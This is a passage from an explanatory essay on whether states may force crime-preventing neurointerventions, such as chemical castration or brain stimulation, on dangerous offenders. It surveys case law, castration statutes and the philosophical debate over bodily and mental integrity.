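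The history puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who wants this power, though it doesn't justify a ban on every possible use. Proper trials should come first, since Moniz's uncontrolled results misled doctors for years. Someone who doesn't answer to the hospital or the prosecutor should decide each case, and the patient should have a lawyer who can bring in outsiders. The burden is heaviest for changes that no later court could undo.

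### Forced medication in American and European law

The US Supreme Court allowed forced medication in prisons in *Washington v. Harper* (1990). Walter Harper, a convicted robber with a serious mental illness, became violent when he stopped taking antipsychotics. By six votes to three, the justices held that a state may give such a prisoner these drugs against his will if he is dangerous to himself or others and the treatment is in his medical interest. No judge has to approve it. In Washington State, the decision was made by a psychiatrist, a psychologist and a prison official who were not involved in the prisoner's current treatment. Justice Stevens argued in dissent that panel members who worked for the prison might put its convenience ahead of the prisoner's interests.

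*Sell v. United States* (2003) dealt with medication to make a defendant fit for trial. Charles Sell, a dentist with delusions, faced fraud charges, and the justices assumed that he was not dangerous. They held that the government may medicate such a defendant by force only if all four of these conditions are met:

1. Important government interests are at stake, such as trying someone for a serious crime.
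2. The drugs are substantially likely to make him fit for trial, and substantially unlikely to have side effects that undermine his defence.
3. Less intrusive treatments are unlikely to achieve much the same result.
4. The drugs are medically appropriate for him.

Courts should normally first ask whether there is another ground for medicating him, such as danger, because that is easier to judge. Neither ruling would allow the state to force the procedure on Karl as first described, because both cases concerned drugs for serious mental illness and he has none. The psychotic Karl could fall under *Harper* if he were in prison. But *Harper* also requires a medical benefit, so it would not permit a drug that made him less dangerous without helping him medically.

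In England and Wales, the Mental Health Act 1983 allows doctors to medicate some detained patients who refuse, if a second doctor approves. *Neuroscience, Criminal Sentencing, and Human Rights* (Shaw, 2022) cites the Act as a general mental health law under which sex offenders can receive libido-lowering drugs. Under section 57, surgery that destroys brain tissue requires both the patient's consent and independent approval, however dangerous the patient is. The same requirements apply to surgically implanting hormones to reduce male sex drive.

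The European Convention on Human Rights bans inhuman and degrading treatment outright, but in *Herczegfalvy v. Austria* (1992) the European Court of Human Rights held that therapeutically necessary treatment is generally neither inhuman nor degrading. Other rights can be limited to prevent crime. For example, taking an unwilling suspect's DNA infringes privacy and bodily integrity but can be lawful (Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen, *Minds, freedoms and rights*, 2026). Altering how the suspect thinks would be far more intrusive, so the example shows only that acting on someone's body does not always require consent.

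### The disability convention and UNESCO

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, gives disabled people the same legal capacity as others and protects their physical and mental integrity. It also requires health professionals to treat them on the basis of free and informed consent. People with long-term mental illnesses count as disabled. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention concluded that forced psychiatric treatment violates it, and that governments should help people make their own decisions instead of appointing others to decide for them. Bariffi reads the convention similarly.

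Many governments disagree. When Australia ratified the convention, it declared its understanding that the convention allows compulsory treatment as a last resort, with safeguards. The committee's interpretations are influential but do not bind governments, and most countries still allow some forced psychiatric treatment. Some psychiatrists also object that the committee's rule would abandon people whose illness prevents them from making any real decision. The psychotic Karl, for instance, might think anyone sent to support him was part of the plot against him.

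The committee's complaint is partly about discrimination, because mental health laws often let doctors override a dangerous person's refusal of treatment if that person is ill, but not if an equally dangerous person is healthy. A state could remove that difference by forcing treatment on dangerous people whether or not they were ill, but it would then override more people's refusals, which is not what disability campaigners want.

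UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for protecting mental privacy and freedom of thought, and for free and informed consent, but it is not legally binding. It mainly covers technology that reads or alters the activity of the nervous system. Drugs can also change people's minds by acting on the brain, but Ligthart and colleagues note that they are not strictly a technology. The recommendation is therefore more relevant to brain stimulation than to the drugs that courts and hospitals mostly use today.

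### Castration laws

Chemical castration is the clearest case of governments using drugs to make convicted people less dangerous. Laws differ on whether the offender can refuse and what happens if he does.

| Place | Method | The offender's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Denmark | Drugs | Voluntary |
| England and Wales | Drugs | Voluntary, with the right to stop |
| California | Drugs, or surgery if he prefers | Courts must require it as a parole condition after a second listed offence against a child under 13 |
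| Poland | Drugs | Compulsory for some offenders |
| South Korea | Drugs | Courts may order it for up to 15 years |
| Louisiana | Surgery | Judges may order it for some crimes against children under 13; refusal can add three to five years in prison |
| Madagascar | Surgery | Compulsory for raping a child under 10 |

The BBC's *Chemical castration for sex offenders to be trialled in 20 prisons* describes the German, Danish and Polish positions. Louisiana's law, in force since 2024, is coercive because offenders can refuse only by serving extra years. Singapore's government is open to chemical castration if there is clear evidence that it reduces crime, according to CNA's *What is chemical castration and can it reduce sex crimes?* (2026).

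In South Korea, a court could order the drugs when it sentenced a man, although he would start taking them only shortly before his release, perhaps many years later. In 2015 the Constitutional Court upheld compulsory treatment in general but found this part of the law unconstitutional, because nobody had to check whether he still needed the drugs as his release approached. Parliament later allowed prisoners to ask for a review.

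The British government has considered making chemical suppression compulsory for sex offenders but has not done so. In May 2025 Shabana Mahmood, then justice secretary, said she was exploring the idea. The forensic psychiatrist Don Grubin told the BBC that forcing someone to take the drugs would be "very unethical" and that most doctors he knew would resist. Forsberg and Douglas (2025), in *Why mandatory chemical castration could be ethically acceptable*, defended the possibility. That September the government announced that the voluntary service would grow from four prisons to twenty. According to the UK government's *More sex offenders given chemical suppressants*, this would give about 6,400 sex offenders access, though far fewer are likely to take the drugs. In November Richards (2025), in *Sexual Offences*, told Parliament that the government was still exploring compulsion. Madsen (2026),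 in *Pædofile kastreres*, reported that by July 2026 Mahmood's successor, David Lammy, was saying that more areas of the country could offer the treatment.

The service was still voluntary that month. Nottingham Trent University's *Challenges and progress in the medical management of problematic sexual arousal* (2026), a summary of research by the university and its partners, describes patients as free to stop at any time. Most start with an SSRI antidepressant such as sertraline, and some move on to drugs that act against testosterone. In small studies, scores for sexual compulsivity fell by about 30% among men who began medication.

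The researchers argue strongly against compulsion. They think it could make patients less trusting of the people treating them and less willing to engage, which might raise the risk of reoffending. They see relief from unwanted sexual thoughts and urges as the main aim, and a lower risk to the public as a welcome side effect. Timpson (2025), in *Sexual Offences*, similarly told the House of Lords that clinicians prescribe the drugs according to clinical need. A court order would make public protection the main purpose and require doctors to give the drugs to men who had refused them. The researchers are still setting up a randomised trial of the SSRI fluoxetine, so a government that made the drugs compulsory now would be acting without the results.

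## Does being dangerous make a person liable to treatment without consent?

English courts imprison sex offenders without their consent, but prison doctors normally give them drugs to lower their sex drive only if they consent. In 2014 Douglas asked what could justify the difference. A prisoner may lose years of family life, work and sex, while an injection takes a minute. If a man can lose his right to move freely by committing a serious crime, perhaps he can also lose his right to refuse an injection.

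Real prisons are often overcrowded and violent, so almost any treatment might look good beside them. Douglas therefore compares the injection with an imagined humane prison, which he calls minimal incarceration. Its inmates cannot leave or choose their company, but they face no more danger than the average person outside, and they keep their access to education, lawyers and politics.

### Douglas's argument

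1. People who commit certain serious crimes become liable to minimal incarceration, whether or not they agree to it.
2. Suppose that rehabilitation, or the prevention of crime that it serves, is important enough to justify confining them.
3. An injected drug might serve the same purpose, so anyone who accepts forced confinement but rejects forced injection has to explain the difference.
4. The obvious explanation is that an injection interferes with the body. But confinement interferes with the rights to move freely and to associate with others, and serious crime evidently weakens those rights. The explanation works only if it takes a worse crime to weaken the right against injection. Douglas calls this the robustness claim.
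5. Neither intuitions about cases, nor the harm that injections do, nor their threat to people's agency (their capacity to make and act on their own choices) gives the robustness claim good support.
6. So if minimal incarceration is permissible, forced injections are probably not wrong merely because they interfere with the body.

The fourth step depends on what a right to bodily integrity is. Douglas understands it as a right against interference with the body, whatever the motive or result. If Smith cuts off Jones's gangrenous hand against his will, he infringes this right even if Jones would otherwise die. A defender of consent can therefore say that giving an offender a drug without consent infringes this right, however much good the drug does. But the reasons for believing in this right also support a right to move freely. Most people would find it abhorrent to imprison an innocent woman,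 for example, even if doing so deterred many crimes.

Some rights survive any crime. A court may not torture a murderer or humiliate him in public. Douglas doubts that the right to refuse an injection belongs with these rights rather than with the right to leave a building, which a criminal can lose.

His conclusion covers only convicted offenders and injected drugs. It concerns only the interference with offenders' bodies, so a drug's effect on the mind might still make it wrong to force it on them. The argument also doesn't support forced treatment if minimal incarceration is itself wrong. Even if every step succeeds, there may be other reasons to let offenders choose between the drug and prison. The argument therefore removes at most one objection to the procedure in Karl's case.

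### Does crime weaken rights over the body less?

The horror some people feel at forced injections in prisons doesn't settle much, because supporters of forced treatment don't share it and it may only reflect the fact that everyone is used to prisons. Douglas therefore turns to two women who have committed no crime. Jill carries a new strain of Ebola that could kill many people, and the only way to stop it spreading is to quarantine her for three months. Jane carries a similar strain, which can be stopped only by injecting her with a drug that prevents her from infecting others but doesn't cure her. Jill refuses the quarantine, and Jane refuses the injection.

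If rights over the body were generally stronger than rights against confinement, it should take a deadlier virus to justify injecting Jane than to justify confining Jill. Douglas thinks it is far from clear that it would. His intuition is that the virus would have to be at least as deadly to justify confining Jill as to justify injecting Jane. He adds that many countries' mental health laws set the same threshold for medicating dangerous patients as for detaining them.

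Shaw (2016), in *The Right to Bodily Integrity and the Rehabilitation of Offenders*, objects that Ebola is an emergency. Emergencies can justify measures nobody would accept in normal times, such as martial law, but crime is a permanent part of life and a convict awaiting sentence is not about to attack anyone. Douglas (2016), in *Nonconsensual Neurocorrectives and Bodily Integrity*, replies that some epidemics move slowly and that some prisoners would be an immediate threat if released, such as a man caught late in planning a mass murder. He adds that if we can't draw conclusions about ordinary cases from emergencies, Jill and Jane can't support the robustness claim either. This last reply is sound only because Douglas has put the burden of proof on those who demand consent. The Ebola case gives little reason to accept treatment without consent to someone who thinks the burden lies with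 the state.

Shaw also objects that each woman's case offers only two options. An epidemic might outweigh both rights without our knowing which is stronger, just as we can know that Charles is much taller than both Andrew and Bob without knowing which of them is taller. This objection seems to miss part of Douglas's test, since he asks how deadly the virus must be before each measure becomes acceptable, and we can compare the two thresholds.

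But Shaw is right that courts usually have three options, and she gives two cases with three options each. Anne, aged 11, keeps taking dangerous risks, and her parents can ground her, hit her or do nothing. Joe sometimes blacks out at the wheel, and the authorities can ban him from driving, forcibly inject him with a drug that prevents the blackouts, or do nothing. Grounding Anne seems better than hitting her, and banning Joe from driving seems better than injecting him, as we would expect if the robustness claim is true.

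Douglas agrees with both verdicts but explains them differently. Hitting Anne involves deliberately causing her pain, which an injection need not do. The driving ban may not infringe Joe's right to free movement at all, because the state could also ban his healthy brother John from driving if the only car John could afford was unsafe. These explanations are plausible, because if the only way to keep Joe off the road were to lock him in his cottage for ten years, the injection would no longer look clearly worse.

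### Which does more harm?

No crime makes people liable to torture, partly because torture does so much harm. Minimal incarceration also does serious harm, since it damages relationships and rules out most careers. Douglas doubts that a safe injection would usually do more harm than incarceration. He accepts that interfering with someone's body can be terrible because of how the victim experiences it, as rape is even when it causes no injury. But children and health workers have injections that they cannot easily refuse, and he thinks somebody would have noticed if this caused them great suffering.

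Shaw finds the comparison with vaccination weak. Health workers can change jobs, and vaccines usually protect the children who receive them. An adult might feel very differently if guards held him down to change his motives for other people's benefit. She cites research in which most psychiatric patients who had experienced some form of control preferred seclusion or physical restraint to forced medication, and still did after they had recovered.

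The patients were in Swiss hospitals in 1981, and Douglas gives three reasons why their answers may not help the robustness claim. Psychiatric drugs had worse side effects then. The patients were already in hospital, so seclusion took less freedom from them than prison takes from a free person. They may also have objected to the drugs' effects on their minds rather than to the injection itself. These are fair points, and the study cannot show whether people would prefer ten years of confinement to a modern injection. But it is the only evidence in this exchange from people who had lived under such measures, and it suggests that officials should not assume that treatment is the gentler option.

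### Does force express contempt?

An intervention can threaten agency by damaging a person's ability to choose, or by expressing contempt for it. Shaw accepts that a drug need not damage this ability, but she is more worried about the contempt. She argues that holding someone down and injecting a mind-altering drug expresses disrespect whatever the official privately feels, just as flogging degrades a prisoner even if the person flogging him respects him.

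Her best example involves surgeons who operate skilfully on an unconscious patient, knowing that she would have refused. They treat her with deep disrespect even if the operation does no harm and she never finds out. Locking a sleeping woman in a room and unlocking it before she wakes seems much less serious.

Douglas answers that forced vaccination in a pandemic does not seem to express much contempt. He adds that if an offender's motives are so bad that they need direct correction, honesty may require telling him so. Prison also implies that a man is unfit to live among other people. Holmen similarly notes that people cage dangerous animals, and that Shaw cites no study showing that prison expresses less contempt than treatment.

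The example of the surgeons suggests that a harmless intrusion into the body can be worse than a harmless confinement. It doesn't show that an injection is worse than ten years in prison, because a prisoner, unlike the sleeping woman, loses a large part of his life. The robustness claim that Douglas attacks is about the second comparison.

Douglas's fallback argument is that some treatments barely enter the body, such as the weak electrical current that researchers pass through the scalp. He compares this to waking someone by switching on a lamp, which sends light through her eyelids and into her skull. Nobody thinks the lamp seriously infringes her right to bodily integrity. If a current like that could make Karl peaceful, the objection based on bodily integrity would almost disappear, and any serious objection would have to be about his mind.

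Douglas told the New Statesman that many lawyers and ethicists simply assume that rights over the body are stronger. The magazine traces this belief partly to the history of medical experiments on prisoners. Like the history of lobotomy, this history supports strict legal limits, but it does not show that an honestly handled injection would wrong an offender more than prison does.

### Is this rehabilitation?

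In *Can Medical Interventions Serve as 'Criminal Rehabilitation'?*, Barn (2016) challenges the premise that prison is permissible. She doubts that confinement rehabilitates anyone, since even in an excellent prison the benefit would come from the classes and job training, which confinement might hinder. She cites a 1997 survey in which 90% of prisoners in England and Wales had at least one mental health disorder, a category that included personality disorders and addictions. If prison does so much harm, a treatment that does equal harm might be wrong for the same reasons.

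Douglas is unsure whether minimal incarceration is permissible, and says that his conclusion holds only if it is. People who would abolish prisons therefore have no reason to accept his conclusion. But Barn allows that a more just system might still confine the most dangerous offenders, those whom psychological help cannot reach. The main purpose of confining someone like that is to protect other people, and a drug could serve this purpose too. Barn complains that Douglas stretches the word "rehabilitation" to cover anything that prevents crime, when rehabilitation is only one way of preventing it.

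Barn also tries to show that the argument would permit too much. She imagines a drug that makes released offenders sleep from six in the evening until six in the morning, to keep them away from gangs and drugs at night. She then imagines a simulation in which offenders suffer the crimes they committed, with their sense of time stretched so that the punishment seems to last longer. Both might be permissible if anything no worse than prison is permissible.

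Douglas denies that he relies on any such principle. He also argues that the two inventions differ from an ordinary neurocorrective, since the simulation deliberately causes suffering and the drug stops people from exercising their agency for half of every day. This answer has some force, because a man in a cell can still read, think and argue. But it depends on what happens to people's minds, so we cannot work out which neurocorrectives are acceptable by comparing injections with confinement.

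Barn also warns that governments once used hormones to reduce the sex drive of gay men, because homosexuality was a crime. These men had broken the law but had done nothing wrong, so they were not morally liable to anything. A conviction is evidence of liability only if the law forbids something actually wrong, as it does in Karl's case.

### Punishment and human rights

Kirchmair (2019), in *Objections to Coercive Neurocorrectives for Criminal Offenders*, surveys criminal law in countries including Spain, Canada, India and Japan, and finds none that punishes people only to rehabilitate them. Courts also aim to exact retribution, deter crime and protect the public. Kirchmair thinks Douglas's argument works only if rehabilitation is the sole purpose of punishment. This seems too strong, since the argument needs only the assumption that rehabilitation, or the safety it brings, could justify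 confinement by itself.

However, retributivists, who think that only desert can justify prison, can consistently accept prison and reject the injection, because the injection is not meant to give offenders what they deserve. Holmen suggests that courts could impose a neurointervention as a punishment in its own right. Kirchmair finds this idea regrettable because it gives governments a reason to make treatments painful so that they count as punishment.

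Once Karl has served the sentence he deserves, retributivists can no longer appeal to desert to keep him locked up. If he is still dangerous and they want to hold him anyway, they have to say that preventing violence can justify confinement. Douglas can then ask why it cannot also justify treatment.

Kirchmair's main objection is based on the European Convention's ban on inhuman or degrading treatment (Article 3), which applies whatever the victim has done. This right would support the robustness claim if forced treatment counts as degrading. Kirchmair relies on *V.C. v. Slovakia*, in which the European Court of Human Rights held that doctors had violated Article 3 by sterilising a woman without her free and informed consent.

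But that woman threatened nobody, and sterilisation is a far more serious intervention than most injections. The court also judges a treatment's severity by its duration, its effects and the person's health. Still, Karl has no illness, so the exception for therapeutically necessary treatment would not cover him, and a European government that forced the procedure on him would probably lose in court. This is a strong reason for officials not to do it, but it doesn't settle whether the law should be different. Holmen thinks an absolute ban gives too little weight to the people a dangerous man may hurt.

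### People who have harmed nobody

Douglas's 2014 argument starts from an offender's crime, so it doesn't make a man with no victims liable to treatment. Yet Jill has done nothing wrong either, and most people would accept her quarantine. Pugh and Douglas ask whether the reasons that justify controlling infections could also justify neurocorrectives. They identify five considerations that guide public health officials.

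- **Gravity.** The worse and more likely the harm, the easier it is to justify preventing it. An epidemic may kill thousands, while most violent offenders hurt only a few people, but Pugh and Douglas note that some proposals for compulsory vaccination concern flu, which may cause comparatively few deaths.
- **Effectiveness.** Quarantine is useless if people ignore it or officials cannot tell who was exposed. For neurocorrectives, Pugh and Douglas cite a review in which 11.1% of castrated sex offenders reoffended, compared with 17.5% of untreated ones. Barn warns that in some studies of surgical castration the comparison group had considered the operation and declined it, so those men may have been less determined to stop.
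- **Cost.** Money spent on one measure is not available for others. By Shaw's figure, a year in a British prison costs £40,000, so confining Karl for ten years would cost £400,000.
- **Restrictiveness.** Officials should prefer the least restrictive measure that works. A nurse can watch a tuberculosis patient take his pills, for example, so that nobody has to hold him in hospital.
- **Proportionality.** The harm to the person must not be excessive compared with the harm that the measure prevents.

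Karl's procedure does well on the first three because of the figures stipulated for it. But Jill is not to blame for her infection, so her case shows at most that public safety can outweigh a person's rights, not that she is liable. Douglas (2019), in *Infection control for third-party benefit*, therefore suggests that quarantine is easier to justify when the government compensates people for lost earnings and disruption. If Karl has never hurt anyone, his claim to compensation would be at least as strong.

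Karl's danger also differs from Jill's because he can choose not to hit anyone, whereas she cannot choose to stop being infectious. The legal scholar Barbara Underwood, whom Douglas quotes, objects that imprisoning people for predicted crimes denies them the chance to prove the prediction wrong. Of a hundred men like Karl, forty would prove it wrong. But a stranger's fractured skull is just as serious when someone chose to cause it, and the forecast already allows for the men who would restrain themselves.

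The difference at least gives officials a reason to start with measures that appeal to Karl's judgement, such as counselling. Douglas adds that people may become partly to blame for the risk they pose if they refuse voluntary measures that would be only a small burden. If this argument applied to the procedure itself, the right to refuse it would be worthless, because people would lose the right by refusing. The argument is more plausible if Karl has turned down everything he was offered, including regular meetings with a supervisor.

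Some philosophers think blame is irrelevant here. *Free will, quarantines, and moral enhancements* describes Derk Pereboom's quarantine model, in which nobody has the kind of free will that would make punishment deserved. Society may still isolate dangerous people, as it isolates carriers of a severe disease, but its measures must be no more invasive than necessary. On this view, Karl's two victims matter only as evidence of how dangerous he is. If the forecast is 60% with or without them, the state may do the same to him in either case.

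Pugh and Douglas would for now restrict neurocorrectives to people with convictions, because forecasts are unreliable without a criminal record and governments might abuse a wider power. But they also imagine a perfect forecast that a man with no convictions will culpably do serious harm, which ordinary rehabilitation would not prevent. They find it hard to see why it should matter that he hasn't committed the crime yet. That seems reasonable if the forecast is certain, but much less clearly so if the probability is 60%, because he might never have attacked anyone, in which case he has not made himself liable to defensive force, however dangerous he looked.

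### Necessity and proportionality

The ethics of self-defence provides stricter rules. Defensive force must be necessary, meaning that no less harmful method would work. It must also be proportionate to the harm Karl would otherwise do, whereas a punishment must be proportionate to what he has already done. Someone could therefore have served all the time he deserved and still pose a threat that justified force.

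Philosophers disagree about how much force is proportionate in self-defence. According to one view that Pugh and Douglas describe, defenders may do no more harm than they prevent. Jeff McMahan thinks they may do more if the attacker is responsible for the threat, because it is fairer for the harm to fall on him than on his victim. On McMahan's view, a woman might be permitted to break both of an attacker's arms to save one of her own.

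The effects of the procedure as described are easily proportionate, since it makes Karl happier. The force itself and his loss of control over his own body and mind still count against it, but they would have to be very bad to outweigh a 60% chance of serious injury to someone else. The cruder version is harder to justify because it makes Karl more miserable. On McMahan's view, it might be permissible for the sane Karl, who would be responsible for his attacks. The psychotic Karl may not be responsible for his, so he should not have to bear more harm than he would otherwise cause.

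Necessity is the greater obstacle, because Karl cannot reach any strangers while he is in a secure and humane prison. But the rule requires the least harmful method that works, so if ten years of confinement would harm Karl more than the procedure, the confinement may be what is unnecessary. Confining a hundred men like him for ten years would take away 1,000 years of liberty, 400 of them from men who would have hurt nobody, and would cost £40 million at Shaw's figure. The procedure would take away none of those years, though about five of the men would still seriously hurt someone.

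But someone has to judge whether confinement or treatment would harm Karl more, and he may prefer losing his freedom to becoming a different sort of man. If both methods protect strangers well enough, their safety gives the state no reason to overrule him. Douglas himself notes that it might generally seem better to require a dangerous person to accept either confinement or treatment, and let that person choose. So as long as humane confinement is available and works, the need to protect strangers can justify making Karl accept one or the other, but not forcing the procedure on him when he would rather be confined.

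Confinement does not always keep others safe. Karl might attack guards and other prisoners, who have the same right to safety as strangers outside. His sentence will also end, and if he is as angry at 45 as he was at 35, prison will only have delayed the danger. The state could detain him for longer, but each extra year makes confinement more harmful and strengthens the case for treatment as the lesser harm. Treating Karl without giving him a choice is easiest to defend if he is too violent for any humane prison to hold safely.

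A government could make treatment look necessary by running terrible prisons. Dore‐Horgan imagines a drug that stops a man's violent outbursts but leaves him apathetic. The drug might well harm him less than more years in an overcrowded prison where other inmates assault him, but that would be mainly because the prison is so bad. The fair comparison is with the best confinement the state could reasonably provide.

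## Is changing a mind worse than locking up a body?

An injection of salt water would interfere with Karl's body about as much as one that ended his anger, but he would have much more reason to object to losing his anger. That extra reason concerns his mind, and Douglas's argument for forced injections doesn't address it. Shaw notes that Douglas himself called a right to mental integrity the "most promising" basis for opposing forced injections.

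The right to mental integrity protects people against certain interferences with their minds. The American Convention on Human Rights and the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights both protect it by name, as Ligthart (2025) explains in *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*. The European Convention on Human Rights doesn't mention it, but the European Court of Human Rights treats it as part of the right to respect for private life. Courts have made few rulings on it so far, so its limits are unclear. The existence of a legal right also doesn't prove that people have a moral one.

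### The gloomy housemate

Douglas (2024), in *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference*, tries to establish this moral right by looking for the best explanation of our judgements about a man called Lucien. Lucien has been a little gloomy and won't see a counsellor. While he sleeps, his housemate puts electrodes on his head and passes a small current through the parts of his brain that control mood. Lucien feels much better for a week, and the current has no other effects. Douglas thinks the housemate wronged Lucien, and most people would probably agree.

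A stranger who compliments Lucien's clothes changes his mood without asking and does nothing wrong, so Lucien's having no chance to refuse can't by itself explain what is wrong with stimulating his brain. People are entitled to refuse some influences and not others, and some deeper right must explain why brain stimulation is one they can refuse. Douglas considers several possible rights and changes the story to test each.

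- The housemate may have reduced Lucien's control over his own mind. But suppose a brain tumour fixes his gloom at a level he cannot alter. He then has no control over it to lose, and stimulating his brain still seems wrong.
- The housemate may have made Lucien's mood less independent of other people. But suppose a malicious barista has been putting a gloom-inducing drug in his coffee. His mood was already entirely the product of interference, and the stimulation still seems wrong.
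- The housemate may have interfered with Lucien's reasoning, since a happier man will form different plans. But suppose the barista's drug makes him gloomy only in dreams, which consist of lying on his back watching clouds and which he never remembers. The current makes these dreams less gloomy and has no effect on his waking life. Douglas thinks this still wrongs him, "at least mildly".
- The housemate may simply have interfered with Lucien's body. But suppose the current changes his brain cells just as much without affecting any thought or feeling. That seems less intrusive than changing his dreams, although the effect on his body is similar.

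Douglas concludes that Lucien has a right against interference with his mind as well as his body. These rights are distinct because a very small change to the brain might change the mind a lot. Douglas doesn't fully define mental interference, but says that altering another person's mental states through purely physical means certainly counts, trivial effects aside.

He also considers whether rights against other kinds of influence could explain the case. A right against mind control would not, because successfully using the housemate's device would seem just as wrong if it were so unreliable that it gave him no real control. A right against influence that people can't easily avoid would not either, because the housemate would still have wronged Lucien if Lucien had known of the plan and never got round to locking his bedroom door. A right against influence that bypasses a person's reasoning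 would explain the case, but it would include the right that Douglas defends.

The dream case is the weakest part of the argument. To isolate the right, Douglas removes almost everything that Lucien could care about, and the wrong that remains is mild. So the argument gives some reason to think the right exists, but little reason to think it is weighty. Karl could make a stronger complaint, because the procedure would change what he feels and wants all day, and so affect his reasoning too.

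But Lucien has hurt nobody. Douglas accepts that people can forfeit part of their right over their own minds, just as an attacker forfeits part of his right over his body when his victim restrains him. Anyone who thinks Karl's crimes can weaken his right to move freely but not his right over his mind needs to explain the difference.

One explanation is that people's minds are more central to who they are than their bodies or their freedom to travel. The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argue that anyone who thinks people own their bodies has a compelling reason to think they own their minds too. Treatment, unlike prison, might also take away someone's will to object, as lobotomy could. These considerations suggest that it should take a worse crime to justify changing someone's mind than confining him, but they don't rule out that some crimes are bad enough.

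### Influence through the senses

Teachers, friends and advertisers change people's minds all the time, so a right to mental integrity can't forbid every influence. Bublitz and Merkel distinguish indirect influences, which people perceive through their senses and process psychologically, from direct ones, which reach the brain by other routes. Pointing at dark clouds to convince a friend that it will rain is an indirect influence, while producing the same belief by stimulating the friend's brain is a direct one.

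People usually care about this distinction because of control. A woman can question an argument before it changes her beliefs, but she can't do that with an electric current. Some indirect influences, however, give people no more control than a current does. A cinema might flash a message on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice. Lucien's housemate might play a sound like the buzzing of a lamp that was on when Lucien once received good news, so that his dreams become happier. Douglas thinks this may be wrong in the same way as stimulating Lucien's brain, although the sound enters through his ears. He also sees a danger in widening the right so far that it covers perfume, which can make its wearer more attractive to a date without engaging the date's reasoning.

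Propaganda is also indirect. Yildirim-Vranckaert (2024) warns that techniques such as microtargeting (aiming messages at people based on data about them) can threaten people's right to construct their own identity. People may notice such a message without realizing why it reached them.

Even when people know what is influencing them, they may be unable to resist it. A prisoner sees his cell all day, but it still depresses him. Holmen (2022), in *Cognitive Diminishments and Crime Prevention*, cites a study by Umbach, Raine and Leonard in which prisoners' cognitive functioning, including their self-control, declined significantly over four months. The study found an association and doesn't prove that prison caused the decline, but it would not be surprising if years of confinement affected how people think.

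Directness is therefore a rough guide to how far people can judge and resist an influence, which matters more. Ligthart argues that directness should affect whether an interference is justified, but that the right to mental integrity should also cover significant indirect interferences. This fits the practice of the European Court, which has treated bullying at school and damage to reputation as matters of mental integrity, though both usually affect their victims through what people say.

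Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno's narrower proposal would protect people only from direct interference that is unauthorised and harmful. Karl's procedure might fall outside this protection because it makes him happier. The European Court also requires "sufficiently adverse" effects, and Ligthart points out that nobody knows whether making someone happier or less aggressive would count. For the body, however, the court's threshold is low enough to include a DNA swab. If judges treated minds similarly, the state would have to justify the procedure, though Karl's greater happiness might help it do so.

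### Do most people think the method matters?

In *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement* (2017), Specker, Schermer and Reiner tested whether people object to improving someone's behaviour with a drug when they would accept another method. They recruited 384 Americans online and kept the answers of the 293 who passed a comprehension check. Each participant read about a 13-year-old who bullied another pupil and was then offered a four-week programme to increase empathy. In one version the child took a daily pill based on the hormone oxytocin, and in the other the child played a video game every day. The researchers described the pill and the game as equally safe and effective.

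Participants rated the programme from 0 to 100 on a series of questions. They preferred the game every time.

| Question | Average lead of the game over the pill |
|---|---:|
| Should the bully take part? | 42 points |
| Should the bully have to take part? | 45 points |
| Should children at high risk of becoming bullies have to take part? | 27 points |
| Should all children have to take part? | 43 points |
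| Would society be better off if everyone had to take part? | 31 points |
| Would you take part yourself? | 39 points |

These differences are large, but participants' explanations suggest that many didn't believe the pill was as safe and effective as the game. They often praised the game's safety and worried about the pill's side effects. Of 202 comments against the programmes, 68 objected to using drugs at all, and 36 complained that the programme was superficial or offered no lasting solution. Some of the preference for the game therefore came from doubts about safety and effectiveness, which the researchers had tried to hold equal. The complaint about superficiality may be closer to a moral objection, since many participants wanted the child to learn why bullying was wrong.

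Specker and colleagues also found that support for making the bully take the pill was about 13 points higher when the bully was somebody else's child than when it was the participant's own. This is a reason to be wary of letting voters decide what happens to Karl, because few of them will imagine themselves in his place.

The survey is weak evidence of how people would judge Karl. It was about a child whose bullying was probably legal, and earlier research by some of the same team had found the public generally willing to use drugs on criminals if the drugs were safe. The game was also not obviously a form of reasoning. It worked through the child's senses, but it might have raised empathy without giving the child any argument for being kinder.

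### Does it matter what officials intend?

Even if prison changes people's minds as much as a drug would, the state may not intend those changes. Many philosophers think that intended harm is harder to justify than merely foreseen harm, such as the workman's death in the trolley case, which the engineer foresees but doesn't need. Birks and Buyx argue that if this is right, forced treatment may be objectionable in a way that a decent prison is not.

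Birks and Buyx are mainly concerned with side effects. A court might order a drug to stop a man from wanting sex with children, but the drug would also weaken his desire for consenting adults. They allow that removing his desire for children may not wrong him, because it is a desire to do something terrible, but removing his desire for adults is a serious harm. Officials will say that they never intended this harm and would happily use a more precise drug if one existed.

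Birks and Buyx reply that the officials do intend it, using the philosopher William Fitzpatrick's account of intention. On this account, people who know that one thing constitutes another can't intend the first without intending the second. For example, explorers who can escape a flooding cave only by blowing up a companion stuck in the exit can't claim that they intended to blow him to pieces but not to kill him. If one thing only causes another, people may intend the first and merely foresee the second.

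Birks and Buyx give the example of a drug that lowers a man's testosterone from 50 to 20 on an invented scale. They say this drop is itself a reduction in how likely he is to have any sexual desire, good or bad, so officials who intend the drop also intend the loss of his harmless desires. A prison sentence might reduce those desires just as much, but it would only cause the reduction, so officials need not intend it.

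Douglas and Zohny, in *The Negative Effects of Neurointerventions*, object that the drug, too, only causes the reduction in desire. Promising to spend one's life with someone is part of getting married, but having less testosterone isn't part of lacking a desire. Lower testosterone leads to a series of changes in the brain that weaken the desire. They add that Fitzpatrick never defines constitution, so the concept can't do much to explain what people intend.

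Vallentyne shares their suspicion. He thinks what people intend depends on what they are aiming at on a particular occasion, so a general claim that one thing constitutes another can't settle it. He also denies that intending a harm makes it harder to justify, because he thinks wrongness depends on what happens to the victim. Birks and Buyx replied that they were only exploring what would follow if intentions did matter.

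It is also hard to accept Birks and Buyx's conclusion that a doctor who relieves a dying patient's pain with a drug that will shorten her life intends to hasten her death. They reach it by claiming that when doctors know that giving a drug constitutes a patient's suffering a side effect, they intend the side effect. Most doctors would say they were aiming only to relieve the dying patient's pain, and this seems a better description of what they intend.

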